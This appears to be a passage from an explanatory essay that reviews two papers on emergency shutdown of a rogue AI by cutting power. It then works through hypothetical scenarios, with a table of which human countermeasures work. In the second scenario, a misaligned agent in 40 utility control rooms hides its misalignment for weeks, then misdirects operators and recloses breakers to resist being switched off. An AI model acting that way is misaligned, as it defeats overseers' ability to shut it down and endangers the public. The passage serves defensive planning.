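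Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that planning and coordination before a crisis would open up better options. Because the tools are so poor, Vermeer considers preventing such a crisis most important.

The paper deliberately leaves out cutting power to data centers because that is a local measure. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore don't apply to a known AI at a known site. If authorities can identify the targets, Vermeer thinks cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region would probably be better than the nuclear option. That option might take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack on them.

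One of Vermeer's tests also applies to power cuts: a measure must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to respond. A regional blackout could easily fail this test because large data centers have backup power, while most homes and many businesses don't. The public would lose power before the AI did. Shutting down particular sites, including their generators, does better, but only if people know where the AI is running.

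Gruetzemacher does consider power, as the top rung of a ladder with three levels of severity:

- At the lowest level, responders disrupt no more than a single data center.
- At the next, they shut down groups of data centers, parts of the internet or fleets of robots.
- At the highest, they shut down power and production across wide areas.

The highest level would almost certainly be a catastrophe in itself, putting billions of people at risk of losing medical care, food or water. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control for good, and would require very high confidence that the threat is real. But the paper accepts that such confidence may not come quickly, and it leaves detecting and confirming an incident to later work. This is a serious gap because officials would be arguing about the value of p in the rule above.

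Cutting power also doesn't delete an AI system. Its files stay on the disks, and copies may exist elsewhere, so restoring power could restart the emergency. Gruetzemacher therefore treats a shutdown as containment, which gives people time to find and remove the system before power returns. The time available depends on how long people can manage without whatever else the shutdown turned off.

The two papers agree on much, but they are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. Both are reasoned arguments about an event that has not happened, and neither reports a test, so they are more useful for showing what a plan would need than for estimating whether it would work.

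### One compromised site

Suppose an intruder, human or AI, takes over the software that sets coolant temperature and flow at one 100-megawatt data center and slows the pumps as far as the local limits allow.

The chips' built-in protection slows them down or shuts them off when they overheat, even if an intruder has falsified the cooling plant's readings. The site could lose a day of work and some equipment before someone switches the plant back to its old control rules.

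This scenario is an expensive accident or an act of sabotage, but the staff can still cut every source of power, because the cooling software controls none of them. If the intruder is an AI running on those same servers, overheating them harms it more than anyone else.

### One agent in many control rooms

Suppose 40 utilities use the same general agent to sort alarms, find circuits and draft switching orders. To save time, 20 of them also let it operate some breakers, though no real utility is known to have done this. An update then makes the agent misaligned, but it behaves normally for weeks.

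When the government orders certain data centers off the grid, the agent directs some operators to the wrong circuits. At the 20 utilities where it can switch equipment, it recloses breakers that people have opened. The operators may at first blame a software fault or each other.

| Human action | One compromised cooling controller | One agent in 40 control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the AI and use the older controls | Works | Works only if each utility can block all of the agent's accounts without its help |
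| Open the utility's breaker remotely | Works | Unreliable at the 20 utilities where the agent can switch equipment |
| Open the breaker by hand and lock it | Works | Works, but takes hours |
| Stop the site's generators and batteries | Works | Works if the site's staff cooperate, since the agent has no access there |
| Give the order by telephone | Works | Works, but operators need a list of circuits that the agent can't change |

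Suppose each of the 20 utilities has two crews and five substations that feed data centers. At 45 minutes per substation, the crews need three rounds, or two and a quarter hours, to open and lock every breaker. Crews at the data centers would also have to stop the generators. An agent with copies at several sites would have more than two hours to react to the first disconnections.

Blocking the agent's accounts would be faster than sending crews, but each utility has to know which accounts the agent has and control them from a system the agent can't reach. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Blocking the agent would also leave 40 control rooms without their usual tool on the same day, which is dangerous unless staff still practice working without it.

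The 40 utilities have separate owners but share one point of failure. If they had bought agents from four suppliers in equal numbers, a bad update from one supplier would affect ten utilities, and the other 30 could still open their breakers remotely. That protection would disappear if all four suppliers had built their agents on the same underlying model.
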